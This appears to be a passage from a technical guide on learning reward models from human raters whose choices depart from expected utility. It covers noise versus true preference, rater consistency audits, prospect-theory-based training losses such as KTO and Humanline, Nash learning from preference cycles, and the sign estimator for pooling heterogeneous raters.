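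Even the stricter test can mislead when it pools people with different tastes. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both pairs and one third prefer the riskier one. If those who prefer the safer option choose without error in the first pair but guess in the second, the safer option gets 67% of choices in the first pair and 33% in the second, although again nobody has violated expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test which allows for any such mixture can hardly ever detect a violation. In 10,000 simulations of people who follow prospect theory, the test that allows for mixtures rejected expected utility three times, while the majority test rejected it 9,727 times.

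A developer can avoid the problem of mixed tastes by repeating the questions with each rater. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* (2024), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each choice 11 times. In the pairs used to test expected utility, students gave the same answer all 11 times in 42% of cases. An error rate of only about 8% per answer would produce that figure if every choice were equally hard.

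The researchers then used response times to separate preferences from errors. For each person's 11 answers, they counted how many times the person had chosen each option within the first second, the first two seconds and so on. If the safe option has at least as many choices as the risky one at every cut-off, every model in a very broad family that fits the answers must give the safe option the higher utility. A few slow choices of the risky option don't change this result, but quick ones leave the preference undecided.

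This method identified a preference in 89.5% of cases. Among students with an identified preference in both pairs, 52–65% preferred the riskier option when both options were uncertain, depending on the amounts, but only 9–14% preferred it to a sure amount. Random error can't explain this kind of difference, so this is the best evidence that many people have common-ratio preferences. However, the study paid for one of 198 choices, and such payment rules can bias answers. The method would also be hard to use on long texts because of the reading time.

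### Asking for amounts instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, propose to replace the two choices with two valuations. With the amounts used above, the questions would be:

- What sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $7?
- What amount, paid with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $7?

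Under expected utility, the two amounts are equal. Someone with linear utility and Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve would answer $4.25 to the first question and $6.28 to the second. If errors are symmetric, a person without a common-ratio preference is equally likely to give the higher amount in either question, however large the errors are.

In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference. They also gave the same people paired choices and showed how noise can produce the common-ratio effect even in people whose valuations show no such preference.

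Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that average valuations can be biased as well, unless people are exactly risk neutral. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount and the correct answer to both questions is $16, which has a utility of 4. An error of 0.5 in expected utility, up or down, changes the first answer to $20.25 or $12.25, which average $16.25. In the second question, the person receives the amount only a quarter of the time, so the same error shifts the amount's utility by 2 and changes the answer to $36 or $4, which average $20.

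This bias makes people appear to have a common-ratio preference, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none, unless people made larger errors in the first question. Comparing how many people give the higher amount in each question avoids the problem with averages but requires assumptions about how a person's two errors are related. Valuations may also differ from choices for reasons other than random error, as Loomes and Pogrebna found for bets.

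A later experiment by McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), reported in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, partly reconciles the results. They collected valuations from 2,102 people for 20 combinations of probabilities. This time the common-ratio preference appeared for combinations close to the classic ones, in which the first lottery is likely to pay and the second pair divides the probabilities by a large number. The preference weakened as the divisor got smaller, and disappeared for the two smallest divisors. The researchers estimate that about half of the variation in valuations comes from real differences between people.

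Raters may violate expected utility in different ways from one lottery to another, so if a project uses lottery questions with probabilities between 25% and 75%, its test questions should use that range too.

### Preference reversals and circles

Noise can also produce preference reversals between choosing and pricing bets. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, considers a 97% chance of £8 and a 31% chance of £32. If people price each bet at random between zero and its prize, the riskier bet gets the higher price 87.5% of the time because its prize is larger. Careless pricing therefore leads to many reversals in the usual direction and few in the other.

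Braga also tests a model in which people always follow expected utility but their tastes vary from one decision to the next. The model can reproduce the usual reversals only if tastes vary in ways that are hard to justify. Random prices don't explain Loomes and Pogrebna's results either, because their participants stated similar values for similar bets. When raters score two AI answers on the same scale, careless scores favour neither answer, so a consistent conflict between ratings and comparisons needs another explanation.

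Circles need a similar check. If a rater ranks three answers in the order A, B, C and makes an error in each comparison with probability e, the chance of a circle is

e × (1 − e)

If a rater ranks A above B and B above C, but errs independently on 20% of comparisons, their choices form a circle in 16% of trios. With pure guessing, 25% do. The direction of the circles isn't good evidence of circular preferences either, because at the 20% error rate the rater chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in 12.8% of trios, and makes the opposite three choices in only 3.2%.

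Evidence of a circular preference is more convincing if the rater repeats each comparison many times and her majority choices form a circle. Even then, she may never have had a circular preference at any one moment. Suppose she ranks the answers A, B, C on days when she cares most about accuracy, B, C, A when she cares most about clarity, and C, A, B when she cares most about brevity. If each kind of day is equally common, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time each. But according to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, related work using their response-time method found that noise can't explain some circular preferences between lotteries.

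### A small audit

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparison labels without ties and asks the same raters to repeat 100 of them a week later. The developer should draw these 100 at random, because repeating only the suspicious ones would make the labels look worse than they are. If 80 of the 100 answers match, the repeat-agreement rate is 80%, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

The 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so the true rate probably lies between 72% and 88%. If the 100 repeats come from only ten raters, and some are more consistent than others, the margin is wider. With a correlation of 0.1 between repeats from the same rater, it is about 11 points.

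The agreement rate limits how accurately any reward model can predict new labels from these raters. The best possible model predicts each rater's usual answer to each pair. If a rater gives the usual answer with probability a, two independent answers match when both are usual or both are unusual:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If raters repeat their own label 80% of the time and all pairs are equally hard, the best possible model would match 89% of their labels. If raters are instead certain about 60% of the pairs and guess on the other 40%, their repeats would still match 80% of the time, but the best possible model would be right only 80% of the time. If difficulty varies between these extremes, the best possible accuracy is between 80% and 89%.

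| Repeat agreement | Highest accuracy if all pairs are equally hard | Highest accuracy if raters are either certain or guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 83% | 72% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% |
| 88% | 94% | 88% |

A reward model that predicts 78% of held-out labels may be close to the highest accuracy the labels allow, so a larger model might not help. If it predicts 95%, the developer should check whether the test pairs also appeared in the training data.

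The limit is lower if raters disagree with each other, because a standard reward model gives an answer the same score whoever reads it. The developer measures this disagreement by having a second person label the same 100 pairs. If different raters agree only 70% of the time, the formula gives a maximum accuracy of 82% for predicting a randomly chosen rater's labels. The drop from 89% comes from differences in taste or in how people understood the question, and a model that knows who the rater is could recover some of it.

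A high limit doesn't mean the labels are good, because raters can repeat the same bias every time. The limit applies only to single labels. If the developer tests the reward model against the majority of many labels for each pair, the model's accuracy can exceed the limit because random errors cancel out.

One hundred repeats are enough for a rough estimate but not for the other tests. The developer needs about 290 repeats with the answers in their original order and 290 with them swapped to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in agreement from 80% to 70%.

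Judging individual raters takes even more repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to labels from inconsistent raters. They found that demographic, psychological and other traits barely predict who those raters are, so the developer has to measure consistency directly. With ten repeats per rater, the margin of error for each person is about 25 percentage points, and most of the apparent differences between raters could be due to chance.

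## Fitting a reward model to raters who depart from expected utility

A developer who finds that raters weight probabilities can change either the questions or the model trained on the answers. Changing the model costs less because it can use existing labels. In simulations, this helps when the model assumes the right kind of bias, but choices alone are not enough to identify which part of a rater's behaviour is bias. Some popular training methods use formulas from prospect theory, though their success is weak evidence about how raters choose.

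### Building probability weighting into the reward model

In the earlier collision example, a learner that assumed expected utility wrongly inferred that a rater had an extreme dislike of collisions, when the rater was overweighting a 1% risk. Tung and colleagues tested whether a learner that allows for probability weighting does better. Their simulated robot moved among pedestrians and picked one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They ran 50 simulations of each action in each scene and described every result by five features: the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far pedestrians had to swerve, progress towards the goal, the smoothness of the path and the number of collisions. The true reward was a weighted sum of these features, with the largest weights on progress (0.30) and collisions (−0.25).

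Simulated raters then compared actions. Some averaged the reward over the 50 results, as expected utility requires. Others followed prospect theory, either with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters or with stronger ones that made losses count three times as much as gains. One learner assumed expected utility and estimated only the five reward weights, while the other also estimated the prospect theory parameters.

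When raters followed prospect theory, the expected-utility learner kept choosing worse actions than the prospect-theory learner, even as the number of labels grew. The prospect-theory learner did worse when raters followed expected utility, probably because it had to estimate unnecessary parameters.

The test favoured the prospect theory learner, because the same theory generated the labels. Real raters will fit the theory only roughly, and Tung and colleagues tested no human raters. They also judged each learner against the action the simulated rater would choose, which is the wrong standard for a developer who wants to remove the rater's overreaction to small risks. Comparing the learned reward weights with the true ones would show more directly whether the learner had separated values from attitudes to risk.

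Fifty simulations, like the 20 recordings for human raters, are too few to reliably include rare accidents. If an action has a 1% chance of causing a collision, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 runs contains one.

With real labels, a developer can fit both models and see which predicts held-out labels better, provided the probabilities vary. Either model could fit labels for 1% risks alone. In the collision example, the expected-utility learner inferred a different collision value at each level of risk, so a developer could detect the wrong assumption from labels at several levels.

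### What choices cannot separate

Varying the probabilities can't separate a rater's loss aversion from how bad they consider a collision if collisions always count as losses and all other results as gains. One rater might value a collision at −5 and feel losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains, while another values it at −11.25 and has no loss aversion. If they value gains and weight probabilities in the same way, they give the same labels at every level of risk, because 2.25 × 5 = 11.25.

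The planner still needs information about which rater it is serving. If loss aversion is a bias to correct, the planner should use −5 for the first rater and −11.25 for the second. If the slow route is worth a certain 0.5, the planner would then take the fast route at collision risks of up to 8.3% for the first rater, but only up to 4.1% for the second. This model is not identifiable as Knox and colleagues define the term, because even unlimited labels from it are not enough to infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour.

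Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

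A rater who always picks the cautious answer could therefore be any of these people:

- She values caution and chooses what she values.
- She values recklessness and always chooses the opposite of what she values.
- She values nothing and picks cautious answers out of habit.

More observations won't help, because all three descriptions predict the same choices everywhere.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify a rater's values and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They show that explanations like these three are all close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language. They argue, without a full proof, that a realistic account of someone's values and biases would be longer. Even if a developer found the realistic account, reversing both its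 reward and its planner would give an explanation of about the same length.

The two raters above are more worrying for a labelling project than the general theorem. Loss aversion and a strong dislike of collisions are both plausible, and the labels fit both equally well. The theorem also covers raters who choose the opposite of what they value, but a developer can rule that out as implausible.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the developer needs normative assumptions, which are claims about what people value or what counts as rational that can't be derived from observation. People disagree about such claims for the choices at issue here. The paper cites a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices much like the money managers' problems in the first section. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds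 after reading an argument. So the developer can't fully determine which choices are mistakes by asking the raters either.

### Questions that supply the missing information

Once a developer has made some assumptions, extra questions can fill in much of the rest.

| What is missing | Question to add | Assumption that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The spacing between outcomes | Tradeoff questions, which cancel the probability weights | The rater uses the same weights in each question |
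| The probability weights | Gambles over outcomes whose utility is already known | The rater treats risk the same way when judging AI outputs |
| The rater's beliefs | "How likely is this answer to be right?" | The rater's choices rest on the stated chance |
| Loss aversion | The same options with a different reference point | The new reference point leaves the rater's values unchanged |
| Whether to keep the rater's caution | "These two choices conflict. Which would you change?" | The rater's considered answer is the better guide |

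The fourth question is the one that helps distinguish the two raters with the same labels. The developer could tell them that the current robot causes collisions and ask about a replacement that causes fewer. A fall in collisions is then a gain, so the first rater should give it less weight than before, while the second rater's answers should stay the same.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested the idea behind the second question, learning a bias where the rewards are known and then correcting for it elsewhere. They simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness moving around a grid towards rewards. A neural network learned from tasks with known rewards how these simulated people plan, then used this to infer the rewards in new tasks.

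Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network was a poor substitute for an exact planning algorithm, and the loss from its errors was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between flexible learning and assumptions about known biases. In a labelling project, that could mean estimating one or two parameters of a weighting curve for each rater, instead of training a network to discover the curve.

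People probably have different biases in different tasks, so a bias measured with money may not carry over to medical answers. Dynamic discrete choice methods, which economists use to infer preferences from a series of decisions, face a similar problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's beliefs can be inferred when the rewards are known. When the rewards are unknown, researchers commonly assume the value of one action in every situation, an assumption the paper calls "far from innocuous".

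### KTO, a training method modelled on prospect theory

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses prospect theory differently. Its method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains the assistant directly, without a reward model, and needs only accept-or-reject labels, such as thumbs up and thumbs down.

1. The developer collects answers that raters have accepted or rejected. Comparisons also work if the developer treats each winner as accepted and each loser as rejected.

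2. For each answer, the training program calculates how much more likely the assistant has become to give it:

   r = ln(current probability / starting probability)

3. The program sets a reference point z, which is the average of r over the assistant's own answers. Sampling new answers for this would be slow, so the program estimates z by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts.

4. Each answer gets a value that depends on its distance from the reference point:

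   accepted: v = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z))

   rejected: v = λ_U × σ(β × (z − r))

Here σ is the logistic function, β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and the two λs set how much accepted and rejected answers count.

5. Training minimises the average of λ − v, using λ_D for accepted answers and λ_U for rejected ones.

Suppose both λs are 1, β is 0.1 and the reference point is 5. An answer with r = 15 is 10 above the reference point. If raters accepted it, its value is σ(1) = 0.73 and the penalty is 0.27. If they rejected it, the penalty is 0.73 and training makes the answer less likely.

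The curve flattens in both directions, so answers far from the reference point have little influence. An accepted answer with r = −55 has only about 1% of the maximum effect on training. This helps if someone accepted a bad answer by mistake, but it also means that good answers that are hard to learn can have almost no effect on KTO training.

KTO takes its reference point and S-shaped curve from prospect theory, but leaves out probability weighting. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that people don't see the full range of answers an assistant could give, so probability weighting doesn't matter much here. A developer can add loss aversion by raising λ_U, which makes rejected answers count more, but the default λ is the same for accepted and rejected answers. After adjusting for the number of answers of each kind, the recommended setting gives accepted answers between 1 and 1.5 times as much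 weight as rejected ones. That is the opposite of loss aversion, though the researchers suggest that preventing toxic answers may call for more weight on rejections.

In GPT-4's evaluations, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without an earlier round of training on example answers, KTO was significantly better for two of the three Llama models tested. Human judges preferred the KTO assistant's answer to a reference answer in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, compared with 62.1% for the DPO assistant. In one experiment, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the accepted answers.

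Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed parts of the formula and tested the resulting models on GSM8K (school maths problems) and BBH (hard reasoning tasks).

| Training method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, default | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a straight line instead of the S-shaped curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with rejected answers counting double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
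| KTO with accepted answers counting double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The reference point and the curve both help. The setting closest to human loss aversion, in which rejected answers count double, does worse than the default on both tests.

### Humanline, which adds probability perception

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, add the probability weighting that KTO leaves out. They start from the finding that people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They argue that if training should maximise value as people perceive it, it should use answers in the proportions people perceive rather than the proportions in which the assistant produces them.

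Nobody can measure those perceived proportions across all possible texts, so Liu and colleagues assume that the weighting curve for money also applies to text. They show that a program can imitate this distortion by randomly ignoring some tokens (words or pieces of words) whose probability has changed too much. A fixed limit on the change is a special case of this rule. Common reinforcement learning algorithms already use such a limit to keep training stable.

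Humanline makes two changes to an existing training method:

- Every few steps, the program replaces the reference model with a copy of the assistant from the previous step.
- Before calculating the loss, the program limits the ratio between each token's current and reference probability to a range from 0.22 to 4.48.

Liu and colleagues applied these changes to DPO, KTO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Training on fresh answers from the assistant usually works better than training on a fixed set of answers from other models, but takes longer. In their instruction-following test, fresh answers gave 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of fixed ones. The Humanline versions closed this gap using only the fixed answers, and the Humanline version of GRPO trained over six times faster than the version with fresh answers.

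In a maths experiment, the Humanline version generated new answers 64 times less often than ordinary GRPO and reached the same accuracy, 59.3%. The results still depended on good data, and performance fell when the fixed answers had very low probability under the starting model.

Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but closing the gap fully also required the limits on token probabilities. The researchers chose the range of 0.22 to 4.48 because it worked best, without measuring anyone's perception of probability. "Extreme" here refers to text whose probability has changed a lot during training, not to text with extreme consequences. Humanline therefore wouldn't necessarily make a coding agent more careful about a one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting a user's files.

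### A loss function is not evidence about raters

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes the value function in methods like KTO as weighting gains and losses differently, "aligning with human preference biases". This description combines the claim that a loss function modelled on prospect theory trains better assistants with the claim that raters' labels follow prospect theory. The KTO and Humanline experiments support the first claim in the settings they tested, but neither paper tested the second.

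The second claim doesn't follow from the first. KTO's default setting has no loss aversion, and adding it made the scores in the table worse. Those scores also come from a model trained on UltraFeedback's synthetic labels, so they can't show how human raters respond to losses. In Humanline's maths experiment, a program checked the answers, so raters' perception of probability had no effect on the labels. The change that helped Humanline most, updating the reference model, doesn't involve the weighting curve.

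Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that DPO belongs to the same family of "human-aware" losses as KTO. But DPO is derived from the Bradley-Terry model, which does not include loss aversion. A loss function can therefore belong to this family whether or not the raters follow prospect theory. They also write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from the one for judging text.

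If raters are loss averse, copying their loss aversion into the training method could make the problem worse. Their labels already reflect it when, for example, they reject an answer that is slightly worse than what they are used to, so giving rejections extra weight would count the same aversion twice.

To test whether raters follow prospect theory, researchers would need to vary the stated probabilities and the reference point, fit both prospect theory and expected utility theory to some of the labels, and compare how well each predicts the rest. An assistant's score on a maths test doesn't show which theory describes the raters better.

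### Models for preferences that run in a circle

A reward model gives each answer a single number, so it can't represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites this limitation as the motivation for Nash learning from human feedback, in which a model takes both answers as input and predicts the probability that a rater prefers the first. The model can learn that A usually beats B without scoring either one.

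Training then becomes a game between two assistants. Each gives an answer, and the winner is the one whose answer the pair model predicts raters will prefer. The aim is an equilibrium, meaning an assistant that no rival can beat more than half the time.

Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time.

| Answer | Average win rate against the other two | Share of answers at equilibrium |
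|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 14% |
| B | 35% | 29% |
| C | 55% | 57% |

If all three pairs are equally common in the data, Bradley-Terry gives A the highest reward. With a weak drift penalty, training would produce an assistant that almost always gives A, and a rival that always gives C would beat it 70% of the time. The equilibrium assistant mixes the three answers so that any rival wins half the time. Against a rival that always gives A, for example, the equilibrium assistant wins 1/7 × 50% + 2/7 × 10% + 4/7 × 70% = 50%.

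Equilibrium training can also change the result when the preferences don't form a circle. In the earlier example with answers B, R and G, Bradley-Terry favoured R even though B won 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. The equilibrium assistant would always give B.

An assistant that always switches to whichever answer beats its current favourite would cycle from A to C to B and back to A, never reaching an equilibrium. To reach one, training has to average over earlier versions of the assistant or use something like a drift penalty.

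A pair model drops the assumption that preferences never form a cycle. But the game still averages win rates in proportion to probability, so it doesn't accommodate raters who overweight or underweight probabilities. It also doesn't measure how much better or worse one answer is than another. An assistant that is slightly better than its rival 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would win 99% of comparisons.

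The pair model may also learn circular preferences that came from random error, so a developer should run the repeat tests from the previous section before switching to this method.

### Pooling raters who want different things

Even if every rater has consistent preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model can rank answers in the wrong order when raters differ. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, take the average of all raters' utilities as the target. They show that the usual logistic fit gives raters with firm preferences less weight than this average does.

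Strengthening an already strong preference barely changes a rater's labels, because the logistic curve flattens near 0% and 100%. The same increase in preference strength that raises the chance of choosing A from 50% to 73% raises it only from 99% to 99.6%. When the differences between answers follow a bell curve, Aouad and colleagues show that each rater's weight is proportional to the average of p × (1 − p), where p is the rater's chance of choosing the first answer. A rater who chooses A 60% of the time contributes 0.24 for that pair, while one who chooses it 99% of the time contributes about 0.01.

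Suppose half the raters care only about brevity and value each unit of it at 1, while the other half care only about accuracy and value each unit at 10. Averaged over all raters, a unit of accuracy is worth ten times as much as a unit of brevity. But if the differences in accuracy and brevity between paired answers are drawn from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of one unit, a logistic model fitted to the raters' choices gives accuracy only about 1.9 times the weight of brevity.

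If answer A is one unit more accurate than B but three units less brief, average utility favours A by 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. The logistic fit favours B because three units of brevity outweigh 1.9, even though about 52% of raters' labels for this pair would favour A.

The sign estimator changes the penalty used in training. Under Bradley-Terry, the penalty for contradicting a label grows with the gap between the two scores. It is 1.31 if the reward model scores the loser 1 point above the winner, and 5.01 if the gap is 5 points. Under the sign estimator, the penalty is the same in both cases, so training aims to put as many labelled pairs as possible in the right order. This penalty is hard to optimise because it jumps when a pair's order flips, so in practice training starts with a smooth curve and makes it steeper over time.

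This recovers the order given by average utility if raters' differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every rater who values something more than average, another values it less by the same amount. In each pair, the majority then chooses the option with the higher average utility, as it does for A and B above.

The assumption fails when a minority has very strong preferences. In an example from the same paper, 70% of people prefer option 1 by one unit, and the other 30% strongly prefer option 2. If the minority's preference is worth 10 units, option 2 has the higher average utility, by 2.3 units. But about 51% of the labels favour option 1, so the logistic fit ranks option 1 higher. The sign estimator would too, because it follows the majority. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that no training method can recover average utility from comparisons for every possible mix of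 people.

The researchers tested the method on 200 digital twins, each made by having GPT-4o-mini imitate a real person based on that person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The twins gave a probability of preferring each answer in 43,834 pairs from an Anthropic dataset. The researchers fitted a utility function to each twin, treated the average of these functions as the truth, and generated labels from them.

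| Measure | Logistic fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the learned and true average preferences | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked against average utility | About 13% | Under 8% |

An angle of 0° would mean the model had learned the relative importance of every feature exactly. The sign estimator improved on the logistic fit even though the twins' preferences didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption. It also did better than a method that sorts raters into two, three or five groups and fits a separate model to each group. That method requires knowing who gave each label. The sign estimator's advantage grew when the researchers made the twins' preferences more varied.

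The people and their utilities are still simulated, and 41° is a large error. The error is also guaranteed to shrink only with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it can take eight times as many. The method is easy to try because it changes only the loss function, but a developer should first check on real raters whether it predicts majority choices better than Bradley-Terry does.

The sign estimator addresses differences between raters. It can't remove a bias they share, such as overweighting a small risk, because the majority's choices contain the same bias.
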